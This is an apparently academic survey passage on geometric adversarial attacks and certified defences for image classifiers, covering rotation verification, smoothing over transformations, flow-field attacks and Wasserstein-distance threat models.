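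Schmidt and colleagues straighten the image before classifying it. They use a spatial transformer, a small network that estimates how an image has been rotated, scaled or shifted and undoes the change. Training one is notoriously unstable, since it may learn to squash the image into a line. They avoid this by estimating each kind of change separately, within fixed limits. *CP²* (2025) also undoes rotations before classification, and it works with an existing classifier without retraining it. It handled quarter turns and eighth turns of CIFAR images. But spatial transformers come with no mathematical guarantee, and an attacker could presumably attack the straightening step instead of the classifier.

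### Linear bounds over a range of angles

None of these defences rules out a misclassification at an angle between two grid points. Ruling that out requires a proof that the label stays correct over a continuous range of angles.

Interval bound propagation pushes a box of images through the network, and the proof has to cover the whole box, even though geometric transformations can't produce most of the images in it. Suppose two pixels both brighten steadily from 0.2 to 0.8 as the rotation angle θ goes from 0° to 1°. The box only requires each pixel to lie between 0.2 and 0.8, so it includes images with the first pixel at 0.2 and the second at 0.8, which no rotation produces.

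DeepG, a method that Balunović and colleagues published in 2019, ties every pixel to the shared angle. For each pixel it finds two straight lines that enclose the true value over the whole range:

a·θ + b ≤ pixel value at angle θ ≤ a′·θ + b′

In the example, both lines are 0.2 + 0.6θ for both pixels, and the impossible images drop out. Real pixel values follow curves with kinks in them, so finding valid lines takes some work. Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues (2026), in *Certified geometric robustness*, break DeepG's method into three steps. For the lower line they are:

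1. Rotate the image by a number of sample angles, and fit the line that lies below all the sampled pixel values but as close to them as possible on average. Between samples, the true value may still dip below this line.
2. Compute a Lipschitz constant L, an upper limit on how fast the gap between the pixel value and the line can change per degree.
3. Divide the range into short pieces and measure the gap at the centre of each. Nowhere in a piece can the gap be smaller than its central value minus L times half the width of the piece. Lower the line by enough to cover the worst piece.

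If the gap at the centre of a piece 0.1° wide is 0.01, and L is 0.4 per degree, the gap is at least 0.01 − 0.4 × 0.05 = −0.01 throughout the piece. Lowering the line by 0.01 makes it valid on that piece. DeepG keeps splitting the worst piece until the correction is precise enough. A verifier then propagates the bounds through the network layer by layer and checks that the correct class scores highest for every angle.

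Straight lines fit short arcs better than long ones, so the defender splits the full range and proves robustness on each part separately. On MNIST with rotations of up to 30° either way, Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues certified 86% of images with parts 6° wide and 98% with parts 1° wide. The second figure was the highest possible, because the network had labelled 98% of the upright images correctly. *Verification of Geometric Robustness of Neural Networks via Piecewise Linear Approximation* (2024) replaces the straight lines with piecewise linear ones. This raised the result for 6° parts to 91%, but increased the time per image from one second to about 28.

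DeepG's main weakness was its speed. With rotations split into 1° parts, it took 211 seconds for an MNIST image and about 40 minutes for a CIFAR-10 image. Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues developed Super-DeepG, which replaces DeepG's repeated calculations with formulas that a GPU can evaluate for all pixels at once. It certified the same share of images, taking 0.4 seconds per MNIST image and 7.6 seconds per CIFAR-10 image. Some of the speedup comes from the hardware, because they had to run DeepG on a CPU.

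Super-DeepG certified 65% of 100 CIFAR-10 test images against rotations of up to 10°, using a network that classified 74% of the unrotated images correctly. FGV, a rival tool, bounds each operation in the rotation formula separately, which is fast but gives loose bounds. It certified at most 23% on the same network, however finely it split the rotation range. On another network, trained specifically for FGV, both tools certified about 63% of 10,000 images. As with norm balls, how much a tool can prove depends heavily on how the network was trained.

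Larger images remain difficult to certify. On TinyImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet with 64-by-64-pixel images, Super-DeepG certified 18 of 100 images for rotations of up to 5°. The network had not been specially trained for geometric robustness. DeepG cannot handle networks of this size.

These proofs hold with certainty, but only for images produced by the stated formula, which uses bilinear interpolation and treats everything outside the frame as black. A different interpolation method or a mirrored border would need new bounds, and the proofs do not cover the photograph that a tilted camera would take.

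### Smoothing over angles and shifts

Linear bounds have to pass through every layer, which limits the size of the network, whereas randomised smoothing only needs the network's outputs. In its usual form, smoothing adds noise to the pixels and certifies an ℓ2 ball. Fischer, Baader and Vechev (2020), in *Certified Defense to Image Transformations via Randomized Smoothing*, add the noise to the parameters of the transformation instead. For rotations, the defender rotates the image by many random angles, drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, and returns the most frequent label. The formula for the certified radius is the same as for pixel noise, but the radius is now an angle. If σ is 10° and the top label comes up at least 90% of the time, the answer stays the same for any rotation of up to 12.8°.

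The argument assumes that transformations add up. For example, if the attacker rotates the image by γ and the defender then rotates it by a random β, the result should be the original rotated by β + γ. The attack then moves the centre of the defender's bell curve from zero to γ, and the formula limits how much this shift can change the vote.

The assumption fails for images on a pixel grid because each rotation interpolates between pixels and blurs the picture a little. Two turns of 15° therefore do not give the same image as one turn of 30°. Scaling has the same problem. Fischer and colleagues compute a bound E on the ℓ2 size of this interpolation error, then use ordinary smoothing with pixel noise to make the inner classifier robust to any pixel change up to that size. The final label comes from a vote over angles, where each angle's label comes from a vote over noisy copies of the rotated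 image.

Interpolation causes a second difficulty. With a norm ball, a certificate around the attacked image is enough, because the ball around that image contains the original. Rotating an image back does not quite restore the original, so a certificate around the received image may not cover the original. The strictest version of the method therefore computes bounds on every original that could have produced the received image, which takes a lot of computation. DeepG and most other methods start from the unaltered image, so they can certify what share of a test set is robust but cannot certify an image that arrives already rotated.

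Whole-pixel shifts need no interpolation, and a small range contains few enough to check one by one. A limit of 3 pixels in each direction allows only 49 shifts, so running the network on all of them can prove robustness within that limit. For larger ranges, *TSS* (Li, Rimanic and colleagues, 2020) smooths over random shifts. It fills the gaps with mirrored content and assumes that two successive shifts equal a single shift by their sum. That seems to hold only if no content is permanently lost from the frame. Moving the row (a, b, c) one step right with a mirrored border gives (a, a, b), and moving it back gives (a, b, b), so c is lost. A cyclic shift would satisfy the assumption.

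For rotation and scaling, Li and colleagues return to pixel noise. An ℓ2 ball is far too small to contain a rotated image, but a chain of small balls can follow the image as it turns. The method has three stages:

1. Rotate the image by closely spaced angles across the range, and use ordinary smoothing to certify a ball of radius R around each rotated image.
2. Compute an upper bound M on the ℓ2 distance from the image at any angle in the range to the nearest of these sampled images.
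3. If M is less than R, every possible rotation lies inside some certified ball, so the label cannot change.

The second stage uses a Lipschitz constant much as DeepG does, with a finer set of angles between the main ones. On CIFAR-10, Li and colleagues used 556 main angles and 200 finer steps. The network only has to process images at the main angles, since the finer steps just involve comparing images. The same bound M works for any classifier.

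Pixels at the border would cause trouble here because they change suddenly as they enter or leave the frame. Li and colleagues therefore black out everything outside the largest circle that fits inside the image. The certificate then holds regardless of what was in the corners, but the classifier can't use about 21% of a square image.

The table gives the share of 500 test images that they certified, with the range for each. The guarantees are statistical, with an allowed error probability of 0.1%.

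| Allowed change | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shift | 99.6% (8 pixels) | 80.8% (20 pixels) | 50.0% (100 pixels) |
| Rotation | 97.4% (±50°) | 63.6% (±30°) | 30.4% (±30°) |
| Scaling | 97.2% (±30%) | 58.8% (±30%) | 26.4% (±30%) |

For CIFAR-10 rotations of up to 10°, the figure was 70.6%. When Li and colleagues ran DeepG with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image, it certified 62.5% at 10° and only 10.6% at 30°. They report 37% and 22% on the same two ranges for the method of Fischer and colleagues. That method reached 16% on ImageNet, but only for randomly chosen rotations, not for rotations chosen by an attacker. Fischer and colleagues report certifying rotations of up to 30° for half of the images in Restricted ImageNet, an easier version of the dataset.

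On ImageNet, the network certified for rotation labelled only 46.2% of unaltered images correctly, compared with 74.4% for an undefended one. Using less pixel noise raised this to 55.6%, but the balls became too small for the chain and certified accuracy fell to 9.8%. The network certified for shifts, which needs no pixel noise, labelled 72.6% correctly. Li and colleagues also attacked both kinds of network. Under rotations of up to 30°, the certified network scored 37.8% and the undefended one 37.0%. Under scaling, the undefended network did better, scoring 49.8% to the certified network's 36.4%. So on ImageNet the method gives a defender a proof but little or no extra resistance to known attacks that only rotate or only rescale. The certified network did better against combined changes. Under rotation, brightness changes of up to 20% and a small amount of pixel noise together, it scored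 36.4%, compared with 14.0% for the undefended one, and its certified accuracy was 26.6%.

### Searching with a Lipschitz bound

With a Lipschitz constant for the network's output, a simple search could prove robustness. Suppose the correct class leads by 0.6 when the image is at 10°, and the lead can change by at most 0.1 per degree. Then the correct class leads everywhere between 4° and 16°, and a few such checks could cover a wide range without access to the weights. For a large network, however, the constants that anyone can prove are usually far too high to be useful.

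GeoRobust, which Wang and colleagues introduced in 2023, searches for the worst case without knowing the Lipschitz constant. As Theau and Ducoffe explain, its box-splitting algorithm, DIRECT, tests the centre of each box and splits every box that could contain the worst case under some possible value of the constant. The best candidate is a large unexplored box if the output can change quickly, or a small box near the worst result so far if it changes slowly. By splitting both kinds of box, the search avoids getting stuck at a result that is only the worst in its neighbourhood.

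If the output has a finite Lipschitz constant, the DIRECT search converges to the true worst case, but only in the limit. Whenever it stops, it has found a strong attack, which gives another upper bound on robustness, not a certificate. In the runway system that Theau and Ducoffe tested, the boxes still under consideration covered less than 20% of the range after ten rounds. They describe the discarded regions as mathematically safe, which goes too far because DIRECT can later return to boxes it has passed over. Their proposal to use the search to find suspicious regions quickly, then run an exact verifier on them, is more modest and more convincing.

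The convergence argument requires a Lipschitz constant, and none exists if the output jumps. This happens when the runway system, which picks its most confident detection, suddenly switches from one detection to another. Theau and Ducoffe excluded shifts for this reason, and they filled the borders of rotated images with mirrored content.

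## Attacks that bend an image pixel by pixel

A rotation or shift moves the whole picture according to three or four numbers. A flow field has two numbers for every pixel, a horizontal displacement Δu and a vertical displacement Δv, so an attacker can bend one part of the picture without moving the rest. The flow field for a 32-by-32 image has 2,048 numbers, and the one for a 299-by-299 photograph has 178,802. Global transformations are special cases of flow fields, with equal displacements everywhere in a shift and displacements that grow with distance from the centre in a rotation.

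Each displacement points from a pixel in the new image to a location in the original. A pixel at (10, 7) with displacement (0.25, −0.5) takes the original's interpolated value at (10.25, 6.5). Every new value is therefore a weighted average of nearby original values, so bending can't add speckles to a clear sky or produce a value outside the valid range.

### How stAdv finds a flow field

Xiao, Zhu and colleagues (2018), in *Spatially Transformed Adversarial Examples*, introduced an attack called stAdv. The attacker picks a wrong label t and searches for the flow field f that minimises

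L_adv(f) + τ · L_flow(f)

The first term measures how far the network is from choosing t. It uses the logits, the raw scores g₁, g₂, … that the network computes for each class before turning them into probabilities:

L_adv = max( highest gᵢ among the other classes − g_t , κ )

Xiao and colleagues set κ to 0. The first term then equals the gap between the highest score among the other classes and the score of t, and it falls to zero once t has the highest score. After that, only the second term affects the optimization, so the solver makes the field smoother.

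The second term is the smoothness penalty. It compares each pixel p with each adjacent pixel q and adds up the differences between their displacements:

L_flow = Σ_p Σ_q √( (Δu_p − Δu_q)² + (Δv_p − Δv_q)² )

Neighbouring pixels that move together add nothing to the smoothness penalty. The weight τ, set to 0.05 in the main experiments, controls how much smoothness matters relative to fooling the network. The attack uses L-BFGS, a standard optimisation method that estimates the objective's curvature from recent gradients and so chooses better steps than plain gradient descent. It requires white-box access to the network.

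On MNIST, stAdv made three undefended networks assign the chosen wrong label to 99.95%, 99.98% and 100% of images. On CIFAR-10, it succeeded on 99.56% of images against a small network and 98.84% against one about a hundred times larger. It succeeded less often against adversarially trained networks, but still far more often than attacks that change pixel values.

### Why gradients work here

Engstrom and colleagues found that following the gradient barely helps an attacker who can only rotate and shift an image, but Zhang and Wang (2019) point out in *Joint Adversarial Training* that it works very well with flow fields.

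A second attack, which Alaifari, Alberti and Gauksson (2018), in *ADef*, developed independently, helps to explain the difference. Let m be the score of a rival class minus the score of the correct class, so that m starts out negative and the label changes when it reaches zero. A small displacement at pixel p changes m by roughly D_p · (Δu_p, Δv_p), where

D_p = (effect of p's brightness on m) × (rate at which brightness changes across the image at p)

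The smallest field that should bring m up to zero, in the least-squares sense, is

(Δu_p, Δv_p) = −m · D_p / Σ_q |D_q|²

ADef applies this field, recomputes D on the bent image and repeats until the label changes, which took four to seven rounds on average.

In this formula every pixel moves in whichever direction helps the attacker, and thousands of tiny effects add up, much as they do in the fast gradient sign method. No pixel has to move far, so the linear estimate stays fairly accurate. A rotation turns all the pixels by the same angle, which helps the attacker at some pixels and hurts at others. Much of the effect probably cancels out unless the angle is large, and at large angles the gradient at the starting point no longer predicts the effect.

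*Fast Geometrically-Perturbed Adversarial Faces* (2018) describes stAdv's objective as highly non-convex, so the solver may find a flow field that fools the classifier but is larger than necessary. Checking for a smaller field with a grid search is impractical because there are far too many possible fields.

### Where the pixels move, and how far

D_p is zero wherever the image is uniform, because a displaced pixel in a clear blue sky takes the same blue from its neighbor. The displacements are therefore concentrated at edges. Xiao and colleagues found that their own fields were strongest along the outlines of digits and objects. In one photograph of a mountain bike, nearly 90% of the flow lay on the bike, whether the target label was goldfish, Maltese dog or tabby cat.

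Alaifari and colleagues measure the size of a displacement field by the farthest it moves any pixel, and count an attack as successful only if that distance is at most 3 pixels.

| Network | Success | Average longest displacement |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, first network | 99.85% | 1.20 pixels |
| MNIST, second network | 99.51% | 1.08 pixels |
| ImageNet, Inception-v3 | 98.94% | 0.60 pixels |
| ImageNet, ResNet-101 | 99.78% | 0.56 pixels |

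The ImageNet pictures needed only about half as much displacement as the digits to be misclassified, although they are eight to ten times as wide. These changes are large in pixel norms, because the most altered value in an ImageNet picture changed by about 0.2 of the brightness range on average, six times the usual ℓ∞ limit of 8/255.

The sizes of stAdv's fields are harder to interpret because Xiao and colleagues give no unit. For a separate run, with τ tuned to keep the deformation small, they report root-mean-square displacements of 0.052 on MNIST, 0.0028 on CIFAR-10 and 0.0002 on full-size photographs. These can hardly be pixels, since moving a typical pixel by 0.0002 would change its value by far less than 1/255, and saving the file would erase the change. If they are fractions of the image width, they equal about 1.5, 0.09 and 0.06 pixels.

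### What the smoothness penalty fails to limit

The penalty depends only on differences between the displacements of neighbouring pixels, so it is zero for any uniform shift, however large. The table compares three changes to a 32-by-32 image.

| Change | L_flow | τ · L_flow |
|---|---|---|
| Shift the whole image by 10 pixels | 0 | 0 |
| Move one pixel by 5 and leave its neighbours in place | 40 | 2 |
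| Rotate the image by 10° | 692 | 34.6 |

The single pixel's displacement differs by 5 from that of each of its four neighbours, and the sum counts each pair twice, which gives 40. In the rotation, adjacent displacements differ by only 0.17, but there are 1,984 adjacent pairs. The penalty is therefore smaller for moving one pixel out of place than for rotating the whole image slightly, and it is zero for shifting the whole image by a third of its width.

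This matters because Engstrom and colleagues fooled a CIFAR-10 network on about a quarter of the test images with shifts of up to 3 pixels, which all have zero penalty. The fields that stAdv finds are small in practice, but probably more because the solver follows the gradient to nearby solutions than because of the objective.

A penalty also does not define a perturbation set. Any field is allowed, and images that are harder to attack end up more distorted. Zhang and Wang object that the attack's strength therefore cannot be set, which makes it hard to compare the robustness of two models. A 99% success rate, for example, means little unless we also know how much the images were bent.

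Two later studies ran stAdv on ImageNet-style photographs from the same competition dataset and measured the distortion with LPIPS, a neural-network distance calibrated against human judgements (lower means more alike). *Imperceptible Adversarial Examples by Spatial Chroma-Shift* (Aydin, Sen and colleagues, 2021) reports an average of 0.021. *SSTA* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) reports 0.1595, more than seven times as much. The studies attacked different networks at different image sizes, but both success rates were close to 100%, so the success rates alone don't show the difference in distortion.

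### Hard limits on displacement

Zhang and Wang replace the penalty with a budget. The perturbation set contains every image the attacker can make with a field in which no displacement is longer than ε pixels. This allows an ordinary PGD attack:

1. Start from a random field within the budget.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to each displacement, scale it to length 1 and add α times the result to the field.
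3. Shorten any displacement longer than ε to length ε, and repeat from step 2.

The attack always applies the accumulated field to the original image, because bending an already bent image would blur it a little more each time.

The attack's budget is 1% of the image width, or about 0.3 pixels on CIFAR-10. Twenty attack steps within this budget cut a standard network's CIFAR-10 accuracy from 95.6% to 0.1%. On SVHN, a set of house-number photographs, accuracy fell from 97.2% to 7.3%. Adversarial training on images deformed this way raised CIFAR-10 accuracy under the attack to 70.8%, with 91.0% on unaltered images.

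Limiting how far each pixel can move rules out large shifts, but neighboring pixels can still move in different directions and tear the image. Ruoss, Baader and colleagues (2020), in *Efficient Certification of Spatial Robustness*, show that if every pixel can move independently by up to one pixel, the result can look jagged and unnatural. They therefore limit both the maximum displacement, δ, and the maximum difference between the displacements of adjacent pixels, γ. In the elastic attack from *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries* (2019), the attacker keeps neighboring displacements similar by choosing a rough displacement field with every component limited to ε, then blurring it. Blurring averages the displacements, so the smoothed field stays within the same limit.

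Smoothness makes the attacker's task harder. Alaifari and colleagues blurred ADef's fields with filters of different widths and attacked Inception-v3 again, keeping the 3-pixel limit:

| Standard deviation of the filter | Success | Average longest displacement |
|---|---|---|
| No blurring | 99.1% | 0.53 pixels |
| 2 pixels | 95.9% | 0.77 pixels |
| 4 pixels | 86.7% | 0.96 pixels |
| 8 pixels | 67.5% | 1.17 pixels |

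They suggest that the 3-pixel limit may be too strict for very smooth fields, which can move content further before anyone would notice.

Hard limits also make proofs of robustness possible. If only displacement is limited, each pixel of a grey-scale image can independently take any value found within δ of its position. The perturbation set is then exactly a box, unlike the set of rotated images, so interval bound propagation can handle it. Adding the smoothness limit γ removes part of the box, and Ruoss and colleagues give the verifier this information as linear constraints linking neighbouring pixels. For one CIFAR-10 network and displacements of up to 0.4 pixels in each direction, they certified 38% of 100 images with no smoothness limit, 46% with γ = 0.1 and 69% with γ = 0.001.

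The last figure is less impressive than it looks because, at γ = 0.001, displacements at opposite corners of the image can differ by at most 0.062 pixels. The set therefore contains little more than shifts of the whole image by a fraction of a pixel.

*DeformRS* (2021) applies randomised smoothing to flow fields and reports 60% certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a radius of 2 pixels. That radius limits the ℓ2 length of the entire field of 2,048 numbers. Shifting a 32-by-32 image by d pixels produces a field of length 32d, so the certificate covers whole-image shifts of at most 1/16 of a pixel. According to the paper, certificates this general cover only imperceptible deformations.

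### Bending only part of the image

Other researchers kept the flow field but restricted what it acts on, mainly to make the changes harder to see. Aydin and colleagues split the image into one brightness channel and two colour channels and bend only the colour. Outlines stay sharp while colours shift slightly across them, which people notice less. The attack has no smoothness penalty. One version also passes each component of the field through the tanh function, which keeps each component below one pixel.

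| Attack | CIFAR-10 success | CIFAR-10 LPIPS | Competition photographs, success | Competition photographs, LPIPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| stAdv | 97.3% | 0.021 | 98.8% | 0.021 |
| Colour only | 98.1% | 0.009 | 96.1% | 0.009 |
| Colour only, below one pixel | 88.8% | 0.006 | 86.8% | 0.008 |
| Carlini and Wagner's pixel attack | 100% | 0.006 | 100% | 0.013 |

Restricting the flow to colour more than halved the distance from the original image and reduced the success rate little or not at all. But on CIFAR-10, the older pixel attack stayed just as close to the original and always succeeded. Aydin and colleagues also left out images with little colour, about 15% of the CIFAR-10 test set, because the attack has little colour to shift in them. Converting every image to grey-scale before classification should remove nearly all of the attack's effect, but it lowered accuracy on unaltered CIFAR-10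 images from 93.7% to 86.3%.

SSTA bends only the salient region, the part of an image that a separate network marks as the main object. It starts with a small region and a small limit on the flow, and enlarges both if the attack fails. Liu and colleagues report success rates of 99.86% to 100% on five ImageNet networks, two of them vision transformers, with an average LPIPS of 0.0038. In the same tests, the colour attack had an LPIPS of 0.0135 and succeeded on 94% to 97% of images. Because SSTA enlarges its limits until the label changes, its success rates do not apply to any fixed perturbation set, and its advantage is the smaller distortion.

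*STBA* (Liu, Lam and colleagues, 2024) describes a black-box attack that needs only the network's output scores. The attack blurs the image to get its low frequencies, subtracts these from the original to get the high frequencies (mostly edges and fine texture), and bends only the high frequencies. It estimates a gradient by trying small batches of random displacement fields and moving towards those that lower the correct class's lead. The field is subject to a smoothness penalty and a limit that rises during the search. With at most 1,000 queries per image, bending the high frequencies fooled an ImageNet network on 99.5% of images, after 205 queries on average. Bending the low frequencies instead worked on only 27.7% and distorted the image more (an LPIPS of 0.06 compared with 0.02). This fits the earlier finding that displacements have most effect at edges.

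An attack that bends only one layer of an image no longer deforms the scene as a whole, and it has something in common with adding noise. When an edge moves but the blurred brightness beneath it stays in place, their sum can contain values that no movement of the original pixels would produce. Liu and colleagues concede that some of their altered images show jagged distortions, which they attribute to the roughness of the estimated gradients.

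## What the Wasserstein distance between images measures

The Wasserstein distance, also called the earth mover's distance, treats brightness as pixel mass, which can move between pixels while the total stays fixed. It measures the least transport needed to turn one image into another. A flow field, by contrast, can change the total brightness: if an attacker stretches a white digit, several new pixels take their value from the same white pixel, and the image ends up with more white than it had. Peleg and colleagues proposed the Wasserstein distance for comparing images in 1989, and Wong, Schmidt and Kolter (2019) turned it into a threat model for image classifiers in *Wasserstein Adversarial Examples via Projected Sinkhorn Iterations*.

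### From a transport plan to a distance

Number the pixels from 1 to n. The cost matrix C lists the price Cᵢⱼ of carrying one unit of mass from pixel i to pixel j, usually the straight-line distance between them in pixels. Mass that stays put costs nothing. A transport plan Π is a table whose entry Πᵢⱼ is the amount carried from pixel i to pixel j. For two images x and z with the same total mass, the distance is the cost of the cheapest plan:

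W(x, z) = min over Π of Σᵢ Σⱼ Πᵢⱼ Cᵢⱼ

The plan has to meet three conditions:

- Πᵢⱼ ≥ 0, since nobody can carry a negative amount;
- Σⱼ Πᵢⱼ = xᵢ for every i, so all the mass of each old pixel goes somewhere;
- Σᵢ Πᵢⱼ = zⱼ for every j, so each new pixel receives exactly its brightness.

The objective and the constraints are linear in Π, so this is a linear programme, which standard software can solve exactly. The difficulty is its size, since a plan has n² entries, or 614,656 for a 28-by-28 image of a digit. The distance is called the 1-Wasserstein distance because each unit of mass moved is weighted by the distance it travels, not by a higher power of that distance.

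The white bar (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0) has three units of mass. To shift it right by one pixel, we can carry each unit one pixel, at a total cost of 3. To turn the whole row grey, half of each white pixel has to go to a black one. This is one of the cheapest plans:

| | to 1 | to 2 | to 3 | to 4 | to 5 | to 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| from 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| from 2 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
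| from 3 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |

Three half-units of mass move three pixels each, so the total mass times distance is 4.5. No plan gives a smaller total, because mass that moves d pixels crosses d boundaries between neighbouring pixels. At least 0.5, 1, 1.5, 1 and 0.5 units must cross the five boundaries in this row, and those amounts add up to 4.5.

Researchers usually divide the transport cost by the total mass to make bright and dark images comparable. This gives 1 for the shift and 1.5 for the greying. The last row of the next table adds a third change, which breaks the bar into stripes.

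| Altered row | ℓ2 | ℓ∞ | Wasserstein, per unit of mass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shifted: (0, 1, 1, 1, 0, 0) | 1.41 | 1 | 1 |
| Grey: (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5) | 1.22 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Stripes: (1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0) | 1.41 | 1 | 1 |

The Wasserstein distance reverses the pixel norms' ranking of the first two rows, so a ball of radius 1 contains the shifted bar but not the grey row. However, the stripes are exactly as far from the original bar as the shifted bar is, because the distance adds up how far the mass travels, regardless of whether neighbouring pixels travel together. Any Wasserstein ball around the bar that is large enough for the one-pixel shift therefore also contains three separate stripes.

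*Internal Wasserstein Distance for Adversarial Attack and Defense* (2021) raises nearly the opposite objection, that the Wasserstein distance between whole images may misrepresent their similarity when patches within one have been swapped. It instead compares the images' internal distributions. It is not obvious that swaps should produce a small distance, though, since exchanging an eye and a mouth matters even if exchanging two flowers in a meadow does not.

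### What a given radius allows

A radius of 0.1 lets the attacker move 10% of an image's mass by one pixel, 5% of it by two pixels, or 1% of it by ten. The attacker can also shift the whole image by a tenth of a pixel, since bilinear interpolation does this by moving a tenth of every pixel's mass to its neighbour. As long as the content stays within the frame, the radius equals the longest whole-image shift allowed, in pixels. The same radius is therefore a stricter limit on larger images, because one pixel is about 3% of the width of a CIFAR-10 image but less than 0.5% of the width of a typical ImageNet input.

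An attacker has no reason to use the allowed distance to shift the image. In a uniformly grey 32-by-32 image with every pixel at 0.5, moving 0.05 from every second pixel to the pixel next to it produces a checkerboard of 0.45 and 0.55. The Wasserstein distance between the two images is 0.05, and every pixel changes by more than the usual ℓ∞ limit of 8/255, or about 0.03. Within a radius of 0.005, an attacker can turn five grey pixels black and five of their neighbours white.

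In *Stronger and Faster Wasserstein Adversarial Attacks*, Wu, Wang and Yu (2020) describe this threat model as a combination of spatial transformation and added pixel noise, because a transport plan can split the mass of one pixel among several others. Their attacks mostly found sparse changes, which moved only a few pixels.

### Dimming and clipping

The threat model of Wong and colleagues divides each image by its total mass before measuring distance. Hu, Salman and colleagues (2020) pointed out in *Improved Image Wasserstein Attacks and Defenses* that a dimmed copy of an image is therefore at distance 0 from the original, even at one thirtieth of the brightness. A network that Wong and colleagues had trained to resist Wasserstein attacks misclassified 86% of the MNIST test images after Hu and colleagues divided their pixel values by 30.

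The number reflects the definition more than the network. A white stroke dimmed to one thirtieth of its brightness has a value of about 8 on the 0-to-255 scale, and many people would see a black square. A perturbation set that contains near-black images at radius zero does not usefully preserve labels. The definition used by Wong and colleagues permits dimming, but their attack never used it, because it scaled every altered image back to the original total brightness.

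Clipping causes a different problem, which affects the attacks themselves. Moving mass onto an already bright pixel can push its value above 1, the largest value an image file can store. Clipping the value back to 1 is harmless in a norm ball, because it only moves the pixel closer to its original value, but it may not be harmless in a Wasserstein ball.

Suppose the attacker moves half a unit from the first pixel of the white bar to the second. This gives (0.5, 1.5, 1, 0, 0, 0), at a distance of 0.5 from the original, or 0.167 per unit of mass. Clipping then gives (0.5, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0), which has only 2.5 units of mass. Its distance from the original is undefined under the linear programme above, because no plan can connect images of unequal mass. If we normalise both rows first, the distance is 0.2, which exceeds a budget of 0.167 by a fifth.

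Hu and colleagues found that clipping put their stronger attacks over budget by 50% on average, and in some cases by more than 200%. The older attack had mostly escaped this because it often used less than half of its budget. Wu and colleagues ran a similar check on 100 MNIST images with a budget of 0.5:

| Attack | Average distance reached | Brightest pixel | Largest share of mass above 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
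| Wong and colleagues | 0.11 | 1.47 | 3.6% |
| Wu and colleagues, uncorrected | 0.49 | 4.12 | 15.8% |
| Wu and colleagues, corrected | 0.44 | 1.00 | under 0.001% |

Digits are especially prone to this fault because their strokes are already white, so any mass that arrives on a stroke is excess.

Hu and colleagues repaired the definition with two extra conditions:

B(x, ε) = { x′ : W(x, x′) ≤ ε, total mass of x′ = total mass of x, and 0 ≤ x′ᵢ ≤ 1 for every pixel }

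The equal-mass condition rules out dimming, and the range condition makes clipping unnecessary, provided that the attack searches for images that satisfy all three conditions at once. Wu and colleagues allow much the same set of images without normalising. They define the distance only between images of equal mass and set the budget to ε times the total mass of the original.

Read literally, the repaired definition can still assign a distance of 0 to two images with different colours. Hu and colleagues normalise the red, green and blue channels separately and add up the three distances, but they require equal mass only for the image as a whole. Suppose a uniform grey image with all three channels at 0.4 is changed to 0.2 in red, 0.4 in green and 0.6 in blue. The total mass is the same and each channel is still uniform, so the distance is 0, even though the image has turned blue. Requiring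 each channel to keep its own mass would fix this. Their attack probably meets that requirement already, because it moves mass only within a channel.

The equal-mass condition also means that a Wasserstein ball does not contain the usual norm balls. Brightening every pixel by 1/255 is about the smallest possible change to a whole image, but it adds mass, so the brightened image lies outside the Wasserstein ball at every radius.

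### Does the ball contain shifts and rotations?

Wong and colleagues said their threat model naturally covers standard manipulations such as scaling, rotation and translation. Hu and colleagues measured how far such changes move an image in Wasserstein distance, averaged over each test set. Shifts are given as a percentage of the image width, and blurs as the width of the blurring filter.

| Change | MNIST, ℓ2 | MNIST, Wasserstein | CIFAR-10, Wasserstein |
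|---|---|---|---|
| Shift by 5% | 5.2 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Shift by 10% | 8.1 | 2.2 | 2.0 |
| Shift by 20% | 10.3 | 4.2 | 3.7 |
| Rotation by 5° | 3.7 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| Rotation by 10° | 5.4 | 0.8 | 1.6 |
| Rotation by 20° | 7.8 | 1.5 | 2.8 |
| Blur, 3 pixels | 3.2 | 0.3 | 0.8 |
| Blur, 5 pixels | 5.5 | 1.0 | 1.6 |
| Blur, 7 pixels | 6.5 | 1.6 | 2.2 |

Unlike pixel norms, the Wasserstein distance here grows roughly in proportion to the size of the change. Doubling the shift of a digit from 10% to 20% nearly doubles the Wasserstein distance but raises the ℓ2 distance by only about a quarter.

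For digits, the claim is partly right, because whether the ball covers these changes depends on its radius. Wu and colleagues attacked MNIST networks using radii from 0.1 to 0.5. A radius of 0.5 covers the lightest blur and barely covers a 5° rotation, but a 5% shift is twice as far away. Wong and colleagues trained their MNIST network with radii of up to 2.1, which would cover most of the changes in the table.

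The Wasserstein balls that Wu and colleagues used on CIFAR-10 photographs are too small to contain a 5% shift of the whole picture. Their radii ranged from 0.001 to 0.005, which was already enough for attacks to defeat a standard network. Hu and colleagues report a distance of 1.0 for a 5% shift, but the two groups measure colour images on different scales. Shifting a colour picture by one pixel gives a distance of 3 if we add up the channels, as Hu and colleagues define it, and 1 if we divide the total transport cost by the total mass, as Wu and colleagues do. Hu and colleagues do not specify whether the distances in their table are such sums. If they are, a 5% shift comes to about 0.33 on the scale of Wu and colleagues, which is 67 times their largest radius. If they are not, the factor is 200. A ball of radius 0.005 contains shifts of the whole picture by only about a two-hundredth of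 a pixel.

Wong and colleagues trained their CIFAR-10 network with radii of up to 0.38, which might be just enough for a 5% shift, but their attack often used less than half of the radius it was allowed.

The corrected definition covers fewer transformations. When a photograph shifts sideways and black fills the gap, part of its mass leaves the frame, so the shifted photograph is outside the corrected ball at any radius. The distances in the table don't reflect this loss because they were computed on normalised images. Scaling has a similar problem, since enlarging a white digit by 10% in each direction adds about 21% to its mass. Small shifts of a digit on a black background conserve mass, which is another reason the claim holds better on MNIST.

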